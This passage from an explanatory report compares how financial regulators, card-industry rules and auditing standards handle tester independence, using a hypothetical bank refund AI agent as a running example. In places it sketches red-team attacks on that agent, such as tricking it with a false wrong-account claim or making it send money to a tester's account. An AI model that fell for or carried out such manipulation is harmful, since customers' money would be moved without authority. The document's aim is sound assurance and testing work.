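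The British equivalent is the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023), which sets out what the UK's bank supervisor expects. It applies to firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, and took effect on 17 May 2024, according to Forvis Mazars' *Model risk management*. One of its five principles is independent validation, which KPMG (2023) summarises as saying that firms should have a validation process that provides ongoing, independent and effective challenge to how they develop and use models. Whoever approves a model should also make sure the bank acts on the validators' recommendations. This duty addresses influence directly, because a validator with little standing can rely on it, but it works less well if the approver is the executive who wants the model in use quickly.

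### The American guidance in force in 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old text.

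The new guidance keeps the principle of effective challenge. The people who provide it need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. But the agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on rigour and effectiveness "rather than on organizational structure". They still warn about conflicts of interest, such as misaligned incentives between the reporting lines of developers and validators. A bank can therefore have developers and validators in the same department, but it needs some other way to show that the validators are free to object.

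The guidance also has little formal force. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices caused by poor model risk management. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. If a bank uses internal audit for this purpose, the auditors generally assess whether the validation arrangements are rigorous and do not repeat the validation. A month before the change, Xiao (2026) reported in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* that risk managers had warned that the US was replacing supervisors with auditors and that this could compromise independence. If supervisors check less themselves, assurance depends more on whether people inside the bank can resist pressure from their employer.

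SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because the agencies consider both new and changing quickly. It still covers older kinds of machine learning, such as a model that scores loan applications. For tools the guidance doesn't cover, a bank has to choose suitable controls through its ordinary risk management. A commentary in American Banker objected that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI agents by themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

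In November 2026 the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners review banks' use of "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant "more independent validation", along with stronger controls and closer human oversight. It judges risk by consequences and autonomy, not technical sophistication, so a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. The refund agent can move customers' money, so its risk would probably rank fairly high.

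However, the framework creates no duties for banks. The OCC doesn't even expect them to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Under the framework, as summarised in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the appropriate independence of testing may vary with the importance of the use. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, now have their own set of questions, document requests and risk tiers that their examiners may use. An American bank can thus expect examiners to ask who tested its refund agent, but neither SR 26-2 nor the OCC's framework specifies who that should be.

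Britain's SS1/23 does not formally exclude generative AI in the same way. Its principles cover the risks of AI in modelling to the extent that they apply to models generally, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). That wording fits a machine-learning credit model quite easily. It is harder to apply to an agent that chats with customers and issues refunds, because the agent may not produce an estimate that validators can compare with an outcome.

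### Bought-in models and the developer's own tests

Banks buy many of their models, and the seller may withhold the code, data or method. SR 26-2 still treats validating these models as an important part of managing their risk, and either the bank's staff or an outside party can do the validation. Sound practice is to understand a model's design, development data and performance, and then to keep comparing its output with real outcomes. If the bank has customised the model, it should document and justify the changes and evaluate them as part of validation.

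In both versions of their guidance, the agencies accept that developers test their own models, but they treat the results as an input to validation, not a replacement for it. Under SR 26-2, testing is a core part of development, and developers may do it together with the model's users. Validators can use the results, but they have to examine the quality and extent of the evidence and do more testing if needed. SR 11-7 likewise called for sellers to supply test results showing that their product worked as expected, while banks remained responsible for validating their own use of it.

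This distinction matters because the seller can only test the product in general. A model that predicts loan defaults may be accurate for borrowers across a whole country but inaccurate for one bank's customers if most of them are self-employed. An honest report from the seller can therefore fail to show whether the model works for that bank.

The card industry treats bought-in software similarly. Qualified assessors evaluate payment products, and the Council publishes a list of those that meet its software standards. Installing a listed product does not by itself make a company compliant with PCI DSS. The company's own assessment should include a check that it has configured the product properly and installed it securely. A product the company has customised needs a deeper review because it may no longer match the version the assessors evaluated.

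By analogy, the bank in the refund example would accept the vendor's red-team report as evidence from development. Its validators would ask which attacks the vendor had tried and how often, and would repeat a sample on the bank's own set-up. They would then add attacks the vendor could not have run, such as attempts to exploit the link between the agent and the bank's payment system. SR 26-2 does not require the bank to do this for an AI agent, but it would be a sensible way to use a report written by people who work for the vendor.

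### When the tester and the operator share a boss

Any two people in a company share a superior at some level, if only the chief executive, so complete separation is impossible. Independence depends mainly on whether that shared superior is answerable for the system.

Suppose a payment company's head of infrastructure manages both the server administrators and the penetration tester. A serious finding reflects badly on the head's own department, and the head also decides the tester's pay. The tester is not separate from the management of the environment and so fails the example in the PCI glossary. If the two share only a chief information security officer who sets policy but doesn't manage the servers, an assessor could reasonably decide either way under PCI DSS. Swift's rule settles the point, because anyone in the security chief's team belongs to the first line and can't be the assessor.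 If the reporting lines meet only at the chief executive, neither rule creates an obvious obstacle. (EU rules add their own limits on internal testers for attack exercises that a financial authority follows.)

The American guidance on models sets no fixed line for independence. A supervisor would look for signs that the validators can change things, such as models that they have delayed, restricted or sent back. Moving validators to a separate department would not be enough if they had never changed anything. Outsiders find this approach harder to apply, because a customer can ask for an organisation chart but will rarely learn how many findings a manager toned down. A structural rule like Swift's therefore seems the better starting point for evidence that a company intends to show to others, with the record of past challenges as support.

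### When the tester advised on the design

Engineers often consult security testers early, since avoiding a flaw usually takes less work than repairing it. A tester who has suggested how to limit refunds may later have to attack a limit that was partly their own idea. This is the self-review threat, and a separate reporting line does not reduce it.

The PCI definition distinguishes performing an activity from assessing it, but doesn't make clear whether giving advice counts as performing. GuidePoint interprets it to mean that a tester should have no influence over the configuration, which would exclude anyone whose advice the engineers had adopted. Swift lists eligible teams but leaves the question to the customer's judgement. For example, a member of the risk office may be outside the security department and still have recommended the control they are now assessing.

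Model validation is a harder case, because under SR 26-2 effective challenge applies throughout a model's life, including its development, so validators are supposed to influence the design. A workable distinction is between objecting to a design and writing part of it. A validator who complains that a credit default model ignores unemployment is challenging it. If the same validator then writes the formula for the effect of unemployment, they become one of the model's developers, and somebody else should validate that formula. The first validator could still validate the rest of the model.

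The same approach would suit the refund agent. The vendor could record which tester proposed each safeguard and have a different tester test it. This takes little effort, and the tester who proposed the safeguard can still use their knowledge to test the rest of the system. It does not work if that tester designed the overall architecture, because they could then judge hardly any of the system independently.

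### When the tester retests a fix they proposed

A penetration tester who finds a flaw normally recommends a repair, and PCI DSS requires another test after the company makes the repair. Requirement 11.4 does not call for a different tester the second time, and using the same one makes sense because they know how the attack worked and can repeat it quickly.

Suppose the tester tricked the refund agent by claiming that a payment had gone to the wrong account, and proposed that the agent should check the account number against the bank's records. That tester can fairly safely be left to repeat the original message, because anyone can check the log to see whether the refund went through. Deciding whether the repair is adequate takes more judgement. The tester proposed it with certain attacks in mind and will probably try the same attacks in the retest. They may not consider that a customer could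 first change the account number in the bank's records and then ask for the refund. Even a completely candid tester can miss this, so testers who assess their own repairs may fail to find problems as well as be unwilling to report them.

It is therefore reasonable to let the original tester confirm that a specific attack no longer works, and to have someone else look for ways round any repair that changes the design. The retest report should state which of these checks was done, because "fixed and retested" could mean either and a reader may assume the more demanding one.

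### When a firm is too small to separate the roles

A shop with one technical employee has no one on staff who can test its systems without also managing them. Under PCI DSS, whether it needs a penetration test depends largely on how it takes payments. Darkpoint's *PCI DSS 4.0 Penetration Testing Requirements* (2026) lists the main cases. A merchant needs no penetration test if it outsources its online payments completely, or if it uses internet-connected payment terminals and qualifies for the matching questionnaire. A merchant that outsources only part of its online payments needs an external test. A merchant that fits none of the simpler questionnaires needs both internal and external tests. The independence condition still applies to a small firm that has to test, so in practice it must hire an outside tester. The contractor who set up the payment page would be a poor choice, even though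 they are an outsider, because they would be testing their own work.

Swift's customers can likewise bring in an outside assessor if they have no internal audit or risk team. Banking supervisors have instead mostly limited how far their rules apply to small firms. The American guidance is aimed mainly at banks above the $30 billion threshold, and the OCC had already clarified in 2025 that its model guidance does not require community banks to validate their models every year. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23* (2023), the policy document behind SS1/23, limits the principles to firms with approved internal models, although the regulator first proposed a wider scope. Deloitte notes that the regulator still expects firms of every size to manage the risks of the models they use.

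Hiring an outsider solves the small firm's independence problem, but on a small budget the outsider may see too little of the system to find its flaws. The firm's one technical employee can help by providing the network diagrams, the source code and a list of the parts they worry about. The outsider should still choose which attacks to try and write the report, and the firm should give customers that report unedited.

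## Attack exercises followed by a financial authority

In the European Union, the most important financial firms undergo threat-led penetration tests (TLPTs), which are covert attacks on a firm's live systems that imitate real attackers. A public authority follows each test from the start, whereas a card-industry assessor usually learns about a penetration test after it is over. The authority's officials can reject outside testers before the firm hires them, and they receive weekly progress reports during the attack.

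The governing law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), or Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) adds the detailed rules for TLPTs. These follow TIBER-EU, an older framework for such exercises that belongs to the euro area's central banks. The central banks updated it in February 2025 to match the new rules, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025). (The ECB is the European Central Bank.)

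### Stricter rules for more important firms

DORA's independence requirements get stricter as the test becomes more demanding and the firm more important. AI laws have no such grading.

For ordinary tests, Article 24 requires every financial firm except the very smallest to use "independent parties, whether internal or external". A firm that uses its own staff must give them enough resources and avoid conflicts of interest while they design and carry out the test. Article 24 doesn't define independence, so firms must judge it themselves, much as they do under PCI DSS. Firms must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year, using anything from questionnaires and scans to penetration tests.

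Articles 26 and 27 add conditions for TLPTs. Designated firms must undergo one at least every three years unless the authority changes the interval. These firms include banks whose failure could endanger the financial system, the largest insurers, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. The authority can exempt a firm that meets the criteria if the risk doesn't justify a test.

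A designated firm may use its own staff as testers only if the authority approves and verifies that the firm has enough resources for the test and has avoided conflicts of interest. Even then, an outside company must supply the intelligence about likely attackers, and the firm must use external testers for every third test. "Significant" banks, which the ECB supervises directly, may use only external testers.

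This last restriction applies only to TLPTs. A significant bank's own red team can still carry out the yearly tests under Article 24, so the bank benefits from its own team's inside knowledge in those tests and from external testers' independence in TLPTs.

### The people in a test

Suppose that the bank with the refund agent is in the euro area and has to undergo a TLPT. It decides to include customer payments, and therefore the agent. Five groups take part:

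- The control team is a small group of the bank's staff who know about the test and manage it.
- The blue team defends the bank's systems from day to day and does not know about the test.
- The threat intelligence provider is an outside company that studies who might attack the bank and how, and proposes attack scenarios.
- The testers, or red team, carry out the attack.
- The test managers are officials of the authority who make sure that everyone follows the rules.

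DORA also covers systems that a firm buys from others, so some of the vendor's staff may join the control team. Their colleagues who help defend the agent belong to the blue team and learn nothing about the test until it ends.

The test starts when the authority notifies the bank. Within three months, the bank must submit a plan that states whether it will use internal testers, external testers or both. Within six months, it must submit a document on the scope of the test, which the bank's management body and then the authority must approve. The document lists every critical or important function and gives a reason for each one that the bank leaves out of the test. This makes it harder for the bank to keep testers away from a weak system.

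AFME, a lobby group for large banks and other financial firms, objected to this requirement in *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards specifying elements related to threat led penetration tests* (2024), its response to a draft of the detailed rules. It wanted the list of reasons removed because the list seemed to imply that a bank should test everything, and it argued that a wide scope leads to more cursory tests. AFME was probably right about depth, but the final rules keep the list, and a bank can still choose a narrow scope if it can defend the choice. The updated TIBER-EU framework treats ten functions per firm as an adequate maximum, according to *What's new for TIBER-EU?* (2025), a blog post by the security company NVISO.

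The intelligence provider then spends about four weeks on research and proposes scenarios. The head of the control team picks at least three, after hearing from the test managers and the testers, who judge which ones are feasible. The testers write a plan with "flags", the objectives they will try to reach. One flag might be to make the refund agent send money to an account the testers control. The control team and the authority must both approve the plan.

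The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a staff login, so they can continue from the next stage. Leg-ups reduce outside testers' main handicap, limited access. Without them, the testers could spend all their time on a strong outer defence and never test the payment system behind it. The final report must list each leg-up so readers can tell which steps the testers completed unaided.

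When the attack ends, the control team tells the blue team what happened. The testers have four weeks to write their report, and the blue team has ten weeks from the end of the attack to write its own. Within those ten weeks, the two teams also replay the attack together and explore attacks that the testers had no chance to try. Once the authority confirms that both reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a plan for repairs. A bank that uses all the time available will need about 60 weeks, not counting time spent waiting for approvals.

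### Realism and candour need different separations

Separating the control team from the blue team keeps the exercise realistic, as in any covert test. The control team must consult the test managers before telling any member of the blue team about the test, and participants refer to it by a code name where they can.

A blue team can still discover the test in ways that nobody at the bank controls. According to AFME, testers often send their fake phishing emails from commercial cloud services, and they tell the providers about the test so that the providers don't shut them down. If a capable blue team spots the emails and asks the provider to stop the attacker, the provider takes no action, and the team correctly concludes that the attacker has permission. The rest of the exercise then measures how the team behaves when it knows it is being tested.

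None of this makes the testers more honest, since a red team could attack an unsuspecting bank and still leave its worst finding out of the report. Their honesty depends on other parts of the arrangement, above all on who else can see what they are doing.

The outside intelligence provider proposes the attack scenarios at the start of the exercise. If the bank's own staff wrote the scenarios, they could choose attacks they expected to fail, perhaps without meaning to. The head of the control team still chooses which scenarios to use, but only from the provider's proposals, and the authority must approve the intelligence report that contains the chosen scenarios.

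During the attack, the testers report at least weekly to the test managers and the control team. These weekly reports are probably the most useful protection against a softened final report, which goes first to the control team and then to the authority. A manager at the bank might want to remove a paragraph about a refund that went to the wrong account. If the testers reported that refund in week seven, the test managers will notice it is missing. The weekly reports do not help if the testers never mentioned the refund.

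The report by the blue team, the bank's defenders, is a partial check on the testers' account. For each step the testers describe, the defenders list what they detected and the matching log entries. They also add any other evidence they collected of the attack. The report may therefore show an attack the testers left out, if the bank's systems recorded it.

The European Commission also strongly encourages authorities to keep test managers away from supervisory work on the same firm during the test, unless the authorities lack the staff or expertise. This is meant to encourage learning and keep the test confidential. A bank may speak more freely to an official who isn't also deciding how strictly to supervise it. However, the separation is only a recommendation and ends with the test. The bank's supervisors later receive the summary of findings and the repair plan, and the Commission wants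 test managers to help them interpret the findings. A bank that fears its supervisor therefore has only a little more reason to be open.

### Choosing the outside testers

The firm chooses and pays its external testers, but the authority can veto a company if it considers that the company does not meet the requirements in Article 7 of the delegated regulation. The control team must send the test managers evidence that the testers meet these requirements before it signs a contract. The test managers do not recommend a replacement, because the ECB's guidance on hiring testers, *TIBER-EU* (2025), rules out commercial advice.

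Most of the conditions for external testers concern competence. A testing company needs at least five references from earlier penetration tests or red-team exercises. Its team needs a manager with five years' experience and at least two more testers with two years each. Article 27 of DORA also requires insurance against misconduct and negligence, and either certification or adherence to a formal code of conduct.

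Under the independence conditions, staff who supply the threat intelligence may not at the same time do blue-team work for the firm or provide other services that could create a conflict of interest. The testers may not work for an intelligence provider that is also doing blue-team work for the firm or for a technology supplier involved in the test. One company may supply both the intelligence and the attack, but it must use separate staff, and the intelligence staff may not report to the testing team.

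AFME asked for clear permission to use one company both to describe the threats and to imitate them. It said this was common practice because it saves time and makes the exercise simpler. The Commission allowed it on the condition that different people do the two jobs. If the same people did both, they would be tempted to describe the threats they already knew how to imitate.

These specific conditions apply to work done at the same time as the test. They don't expressly exclude a company that designed the bank's defences last year and now attacks them, although that arrangement is a clear self-review threat. An authority could still object under DORA's general requirement for independent parties, but it would have to ask about the company's earlier work.

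The veto also can't remove the self-interest threat. It keeps out unqualified companies, but a bank may still pick the least demanding of the qualified ones and hire it again three years later. European banks keep the power to choose, which the factories in Gujarat lost, and the rules rely on the authority's presence during the test to limit the harm. This seems a reasonable compromise for work too specialised to assign at random.

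In exceptional circumstances, a firm that cannot find testers who meet all the conditions in Article 7 may hire a company that meets only some of them. It must reduce the resulting risks and record how it did so.

### When the testers are employees

Article 15 covers firms that use their own staff as testers. The firm needs a written policy that sets criteria for judging testers' suitability, competence and possible conflicts of interest, defines managers' responsibilities during the test, and provides for training in penetration testing and red teaming. The team must have a leader and at least two other members. Every member must have worked for the firm, or for a technology company in the same group, for the previous 12 months.

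Article 15 does not define a conflict of interest. The firm writes its own criteria, and the authority decides case by case whether the firm has avoided conflicts. For example, the article does not specifically prohibit using a tester who reports to the head of payments, but a careful official should still refuse to approve that tester for an attack on the payment system. This approach is harder for an outsider to check than Swift's list of eligible teams, but it lets the authority consider pay, friendships and past projects.

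Requiring testers to have been employed for 12 months is an odd test of independence, because testers learn the firm's systems over that time but the familiarity threat also grows. The rule's main value may be to stop a firm from hiring a few contractors shortly before the test and presenting them as its own team. The draft rules required two years, which AFME called arbitrary and highly restrictive, and the final text cut this to one.

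Firms that use their own staff as testers must disclose this in the plan they send to the authority at the start, in the red team's report and in the summary of findings. Testers from a technology company in the same group also count as internal, so a bank cannot make its red team external by moving it to a sister company.

If a team includes both employees and outside testers, the whole test counts as internal. Otherwise a firm could add one outsider to a team of five employees and claim to have met the requirement for external testers. According to NVISO, the updated TIBER-EU framework recommends bringing in an experienced external test manager when a firm uses internal testers. This may well improve the test, but it would not help the firm meet the requirement.

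### Three tests at two firms

Suppose a significant bank and a payment company that handles €200 billion a year both have their first TLPT in 2027, the authority keeps the three-year interval, and the payment company uses its own staff as often as it can.

| Year | Testers at the payment company | Testers at the significant bank |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Its own staff, if the authority approves | External |
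| 2030 | Its own staff or a mixed team, if the authority approves | External |
| 2033 | External, with no employees on the team | External |

An outside company supplies the threat intelligence in all six tests. If the payment company repeats the pattern, its next external test will be in 2042, nine years after the last. Starting with an external test in 2027 would leave the same gap, because the next would be due in 2036. It would still be better for anyone who has to rely on the results, since the authority could then compare the employees' later reports with an external one.

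The external test also gives internal testers a reason to be candid. If outsiders break into the payment company in 2033 by a route that already existed in 2030, someone will ask why the internal testers didn't report it. However, this check is much weaker than the random rechecks in Gujarat, because the payment company's staff know years ahead when the external test will happen. By then, the company may have replaced the system, and the people who tested it may have left.

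The significant bank always uses outside testers, but neither DORA nor the delegated regulation makes a firm change its testing company after a certain number of tests. The same company could attack the bank in 2027, 2030 and 2033, by which time it would know the systems well and its staff might have grown fond of the client. A bank that wants its results to convince others could use at least two companies over the three tests.

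### Should large banks be able to test themselves?

AFME called the ban on internal testers at significant banks a missed opportunity. It argued that these banks have spent years building teams of experts, who are scarce. It also argued that DORA would increase demand for outside testers, which would raise prices and might leave some firms unable to find anyone suitable. AFME expected the ban to make banks see a TLPT as enforcement rather than a chance to learn, and so become defensive instead of welcoming a difficult attack. It proposed letting significant banks use their own staff and bring in outside testers periodically, as other firms can.

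The scarcity argument is serious because independence doesn't make up for a lack of skill. DORA lets other designated firms use their own employees as testers, so the legislators evidently saw some value in them. But a large bank's failure could do far more damage than a smaller firm's, and more people outside the bank depend on the result of its test. The bank can still use its in-house experts for the yearly tests, and some can join the control team, where they help set the scope and decide which leg-ups to offer.

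It is less clear that external testers make a bank defensive. The authority receives the findings whoever carries out the attack, so a bank that worries about this has the same reason to worry when its own staff do the testing. The separation between test managers and supervisors addresses that worry more directly. AFME's response reports its members' views and gives no figures on how openly banks behave with external or internal testers.

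The ban is in DORA itself, so only the legislators could have removed it, not the supervisory authorities that drafted the detailed rules. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that in November 2025 the ECB published a guide to how it will apply TIBER-EU to significant banks, for which it is the responsible authority. The ECB (2025) notes in the guide that it may change how often a bank must be tested, which could ease a shortage of testers without letting banks use their own.

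### Britain's CBEST scheme

British regulators have run a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014. Under the Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a firm hires one independent company for the threat intelligence and another for the attack, and both must be CBEST-accredited. Participants of any size therefore can't use their own employees as the attackers, which is roughly the rule the EU applies to significant banks.

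AFME liked the accreditation. It considered the EU's requirement of five years' experience arbitrary and thought a central list of accredited testers would be a better guide to quality. The EU kept the requirement. Accreditation would give a bank better evidence of competence, but it wouldn't remove the self-interest threat.

The two schemes differ more in the role of the supervisor. In CBEST, the regulator's team includes supervisors as well as cyber specialists, and the regulator uses the results to form its view of the firm's security. The firm must hand over the documents promptly, with nothing removed unless the rules require it. It also needs the regulator's consent to change who is in its control group, the British equivalent of the control team.

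A British supervisor thus sees the evidence directly, while an EU supervisor may have to wait for a summary. The drawback of the British approach is that the firm knows from the first meeting that it is dealing with its supervisors. The EU's approach is better suited to an exercise meant mainly for learning, and the British one to an exercise meant to inform supervision. For an outsider relying on the test, the British approach has the advantage that fewer people can soften the findings before they reach someone with power over the firm.

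Regulators have also learned from CBEST the value of attacks that start with an insider's privileges or come through a supplier. Such attacks test the controls inside the network, where defences may be weaker than at the edge. External testers who start with an insider's access have some of the advantages of internal testers but don't depend on the firm for their careers.

### What the authority's attestation covers

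At the end of an EU test, the authority gives the firm an attestation under Article 26 of DORA confirming that, according to the documents, the firm carried out the test as required. The attestation is meant to let authorities in different countries recognise one another's tests, so that a bank with branches in five countries does not need five tests.

The attestation must give the start and end dates, the functions in scope and any of those that went untested after all. It states how many days the attack lasted, which other firms and technology suppliers took part, and which documents the authority examined. It also discloses whether the firm used internal testers and whether it hired outsiders under the exception for those who miss some of the conditions. (The annex cites this exception by an article number that doesn't fit the final text and is apparently left over from the draft.)

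The attestation does not have to state what the testers found. A bank whose testers captured every flag could receive the same attestation as one whose testers captured none, as long as both followed the rules. The attestation is also not evidence that the bank has fixed anything. The bank must submit a repair plan before receiving it, but the repairs may take much longer, and AFME expects some to take more than a year. Assessing the bank's security therefore requires the summary of findings and later evidence of the repairs.

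In assurance terms, the authority reaches a conclusion about the test, not the system. It is well placed to do so because it isn't the responsible party, it can apply stated requirements, and it has watched the whole exercise. But it also approved the scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan, so when it attests that the test was adequate, it is partly judging its own decisions. This self-review threat is mild, and it matters less than it would for a commercial tester because the authority doesn't depend on the bank for contracts.

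The attestation would be of limited use to the refund agent's vendor because it belongs to the bank and covers the agent only as part of that bank's systems. Another bank may have connected the agent to its payments in a different way, and a later version of the agent may respond differently to the same attack.

DORA does offer suppliers pooled testing, in which several customers share one test. It is available when an ordinary TLPT would probably harm the supplier's service to customers outside DORA or the confidentiality of their data. The supplier hires the tester, which must be external, and one of the participating financial firms directs the test. AFME doubts that such tests can work as the draft rules described them, because every participant would want a say in the choice of testers and would worry about showing its weaknesses to competitors.

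## When an auditor may rely on someone else's test

A financial authority that follows an attack exercise sees much of the evidence as it comes in. An auditor usually arrives after the test is over and must decide how far to trust someone else's report. Auditors of company accounts routinely face this problem, since most of the invoices, stock counts and spreadsheets they examine come from the company itself. They often give such evidence less weight and do more checking, but seldom have to reject it because of its source.

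### How auditors rank evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 1105* requires auditors to obtain evidence that is sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant and reliable. Auditors need more evidence when the risk is higher and less when the evidence is better. But they can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind, so ten clean reports from the engineer who built the refund agent are not much better than one.

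Relevance depends partly on whether a check can catch the error that matters. A company's red-team report is more likely to understate the flaws than to include invented ones. If an auditor picks five flaws from the report and confirms that they existed, the check doesn't show whether the testers left others out. To find omissions, the auditor has to start from another source, such as the testers' logs, and check whether the flaws recorded there appear in the report.

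AS 1105 has four general rules on reliability:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone.
- Evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly.
- Original documents are more reliable than copies or converted files.
- A company's own information is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it.

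The international standard, ISA 500, has a very similar ranking and also places documents above spoken evidence. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is revising it. Comments on the board's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2026) are due by 15 December 2026, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets late 2027 for the final text.

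The first rule requires testers to have knowledge as well as independence. If an outside tester saw only the refund agent's chat window, while the vendor's own team spent weeks attacking the agent's connection to the payment system, the outsider's evidence is more reliable but the vendor's is more relevant. The PCAOB's *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* (2021) describes relevance and reliability as interrelated, so an auditor can't choose between the two sources on independence alone.

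An outside tester's report tends to reach the auditor as a PDF from the company, which could have edited it. For financial years starting on or after 15 December 2025, a PCAOB (2025) rule requires auditors to find out where such electronic information came from and how the company received and stored it. They must then test either whether the company changed it or the controls that would prevent a change. The PCAOB's examples are everyday records such as purchase orders, but a penetration tester's PDF fits the description. The easiest precaution is to ask the testing firm to send the auditor a copy directly. Auditors must also consider any disclaimers a third party attaches, such as a penetration tester's limits on scope and dates.

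### Using the work of internal auditors

A separate rule, AS 2605, covers evidence from a company's internal auditors. According to the IIA (2026), it has changed little since 2003. It is based on the PCAOB's *AU Section 322*, which acknowledges that internal auditors are not independent of the company. The external auditor can still use their work after assessing their competence and objectivity.

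Evidence of competence includes experience, professional certificates, supervision and the quality of working papers. To judge objectivity, the external auditor looks at whom the head of internal audit reports to, whether they have direct access to the board, and whether the board oversees decisions about their employment. The external auditor also looks for policies that keep people from auditing areas where their relatives hold important jobs, where they recently worked, or where they are about to work. A tester who will join the refund agent's product team next month has a reason to test the agent less rigorously, and this kind of conflict is easy to overlook in a red team.

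How much of their own testing external auditors can then skip depends on what is being tested. As the sums get larger and either the risk or the room for judgement grows, they must do more tests of their own. If the risk is low, they may accept internal auditors' work on whether the company has the cash it reports, but they can't rely on that work alone for a valuation that rests on significant estimates. A red-team report contains both matters of record, such as whether the team ran a test on 3 March, and judgements, such as the decision to rate a strange refund as "low severity". An auditor should be slower to accept the judgements from the vendor's staff.

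External auditors also have to test some of the internal auditors' work, by re-examining the same items or examining similar ones, and compare the results. American audits outside the PCAOB's remit follow a newer rule, SAS 128. Johnson explains that external auditors should repeat part of the work and read the internal auditors' reports on it.

The international equivalent, ISA 610, requires internal auditors to take a systematic and disciplined approach, including quality control, in addition to being competent and objective. For a red team, this would mean written plans, a record of every attempt and a second person who reviews the conclusions. A skilled tester who works without these may find more flaws than a methodical team but leave the auditor with nothing to check. Under the Australian version, the AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 610 Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013), the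 external auditor decides whether to use the work, in which areas and to what extent.

Reliance still requires a minimum level of objectivity. Under ISA 610, external auditors can't use internal auditors' work if the internal audit function's position and policies don't adequately support objectivity. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which covers audits of controls over financial reporting, applies a similar limit to other employees and to outsiders working for management. Auditors may not use the work of people with low objectivity, however competent they are. "Using" someone's work means letting it replace some of the auditor's own tests. An auditor can still read the report by the engineer who built the refund agent and follow up on its findings, but can't do less testing because of it.

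The IIA's *PCAOB Auditing Standard 2605* proposes a simpler way for auditors to judge internal auditors' competence and objectivity, by checking whether they conform to the IIA's own standards. Those standards require an outside quality assessment at least every five years. This approach would make decisions more predictable, although the IIA has an obvious interest in the proposal. It also wouldn't help much with adversarial tests, since a well-run internal audit department may have nobody who can attack an AI agent.

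Most red teams aren't part of internal audit, so AS 2605 doesn't apply to them directly. In an audit under PCAOB rules, a red team's report would normally count as information the company produced. The auditor would have to test the report's accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them, and judge whether it was detailed enough to use.

### Experts whom management hires

Companies also give auditors the work of specialists, such as the engineer who estimates how much oil is in a field. An appendix to AS 1105 requires the auditor to assess the specialist's skill and standing, and whether the company could significantly affect the specialist's judgement through employment, ownership, contracts or family ties. The more influence the company has, the more persuasive the evidence must be that the specialist's data, assumptions and methods are sound. A conflict of interest ordinarily calls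 for additional procedures but doesn't automatically disqualify the work. ISA 500 similarly requires auditors to evaluate the competence, capabilities and objectivity of an expert whom management uses.

The PCAOB's appendix excludes people with specialised skill in information technology, so an auditor can't apply it directly to a penetration tester. The general rules on evidence apply instead. The appendix is still a useful guide because it treats a company's influence over an expert as a matter of degree. An outside tester whom the vendor chose and paid is more independent than an employee, but less independent than someone with no ties to the vendor.

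### What a SOC 2 report covers

Customers of a technology supplier are most likely to meet these questions in a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. It belongs to a family of reports that the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, established in 2011. Licensed accountants examine a service provider's controls over its customers' data under the AICPA's attestation standards, which are separate from the rules for auditing accounts but require similar reasoning about evidence. A SOC 2 report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

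The accountant must be independent of the service provider. If another company is also responsible for part of what the accountant examines, the accountant must be independent of that company too, as the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* explains. (The magazine belongs to the AICPA.)

No such rule applies to the penetration tester. The AICPA's criteria for SOC 2 list penetration tests, vulnerability scans and internal audit among the ways a company may evaluate its controls. The list appears in the "points of focus", which are illustrations, not requirements, so a company can get a SOC 2 report without a penetration test if its other controls meet the criteria. The criteria date from 2017 and the current points of focus from 2022. According to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, the changes to the attestation standards proposed in 2026 would not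 alter them.

The company's description of its controls can set a stricter requirement. If the company writes that an outside firm performs a penetration test every year, the auditor has to check that an outside firm did so. If it writes only that it "performs annual penetration testing", a report by its own staff is enough.

### Two claims that one test report can support

Suppose the vendor's control is "The security team tests the refund agent before each major release, and engineers fix serious findings before launch." The accountant asks for the test reports, compares their dates with the release dates, and checks the repair records to see whether the serious findings were fixed before launch. If everything matches, the accountant writes "no exceptions noted" beside the control.

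The test report supports the claim that the vendor runs tests and fixes the problems it finds. The bank may instead want to know whether the agent resists attack, and the report's value as evidence for that claim is quite different.

| | "We test and repair" | "The system resists attack" |
|---|---|---|
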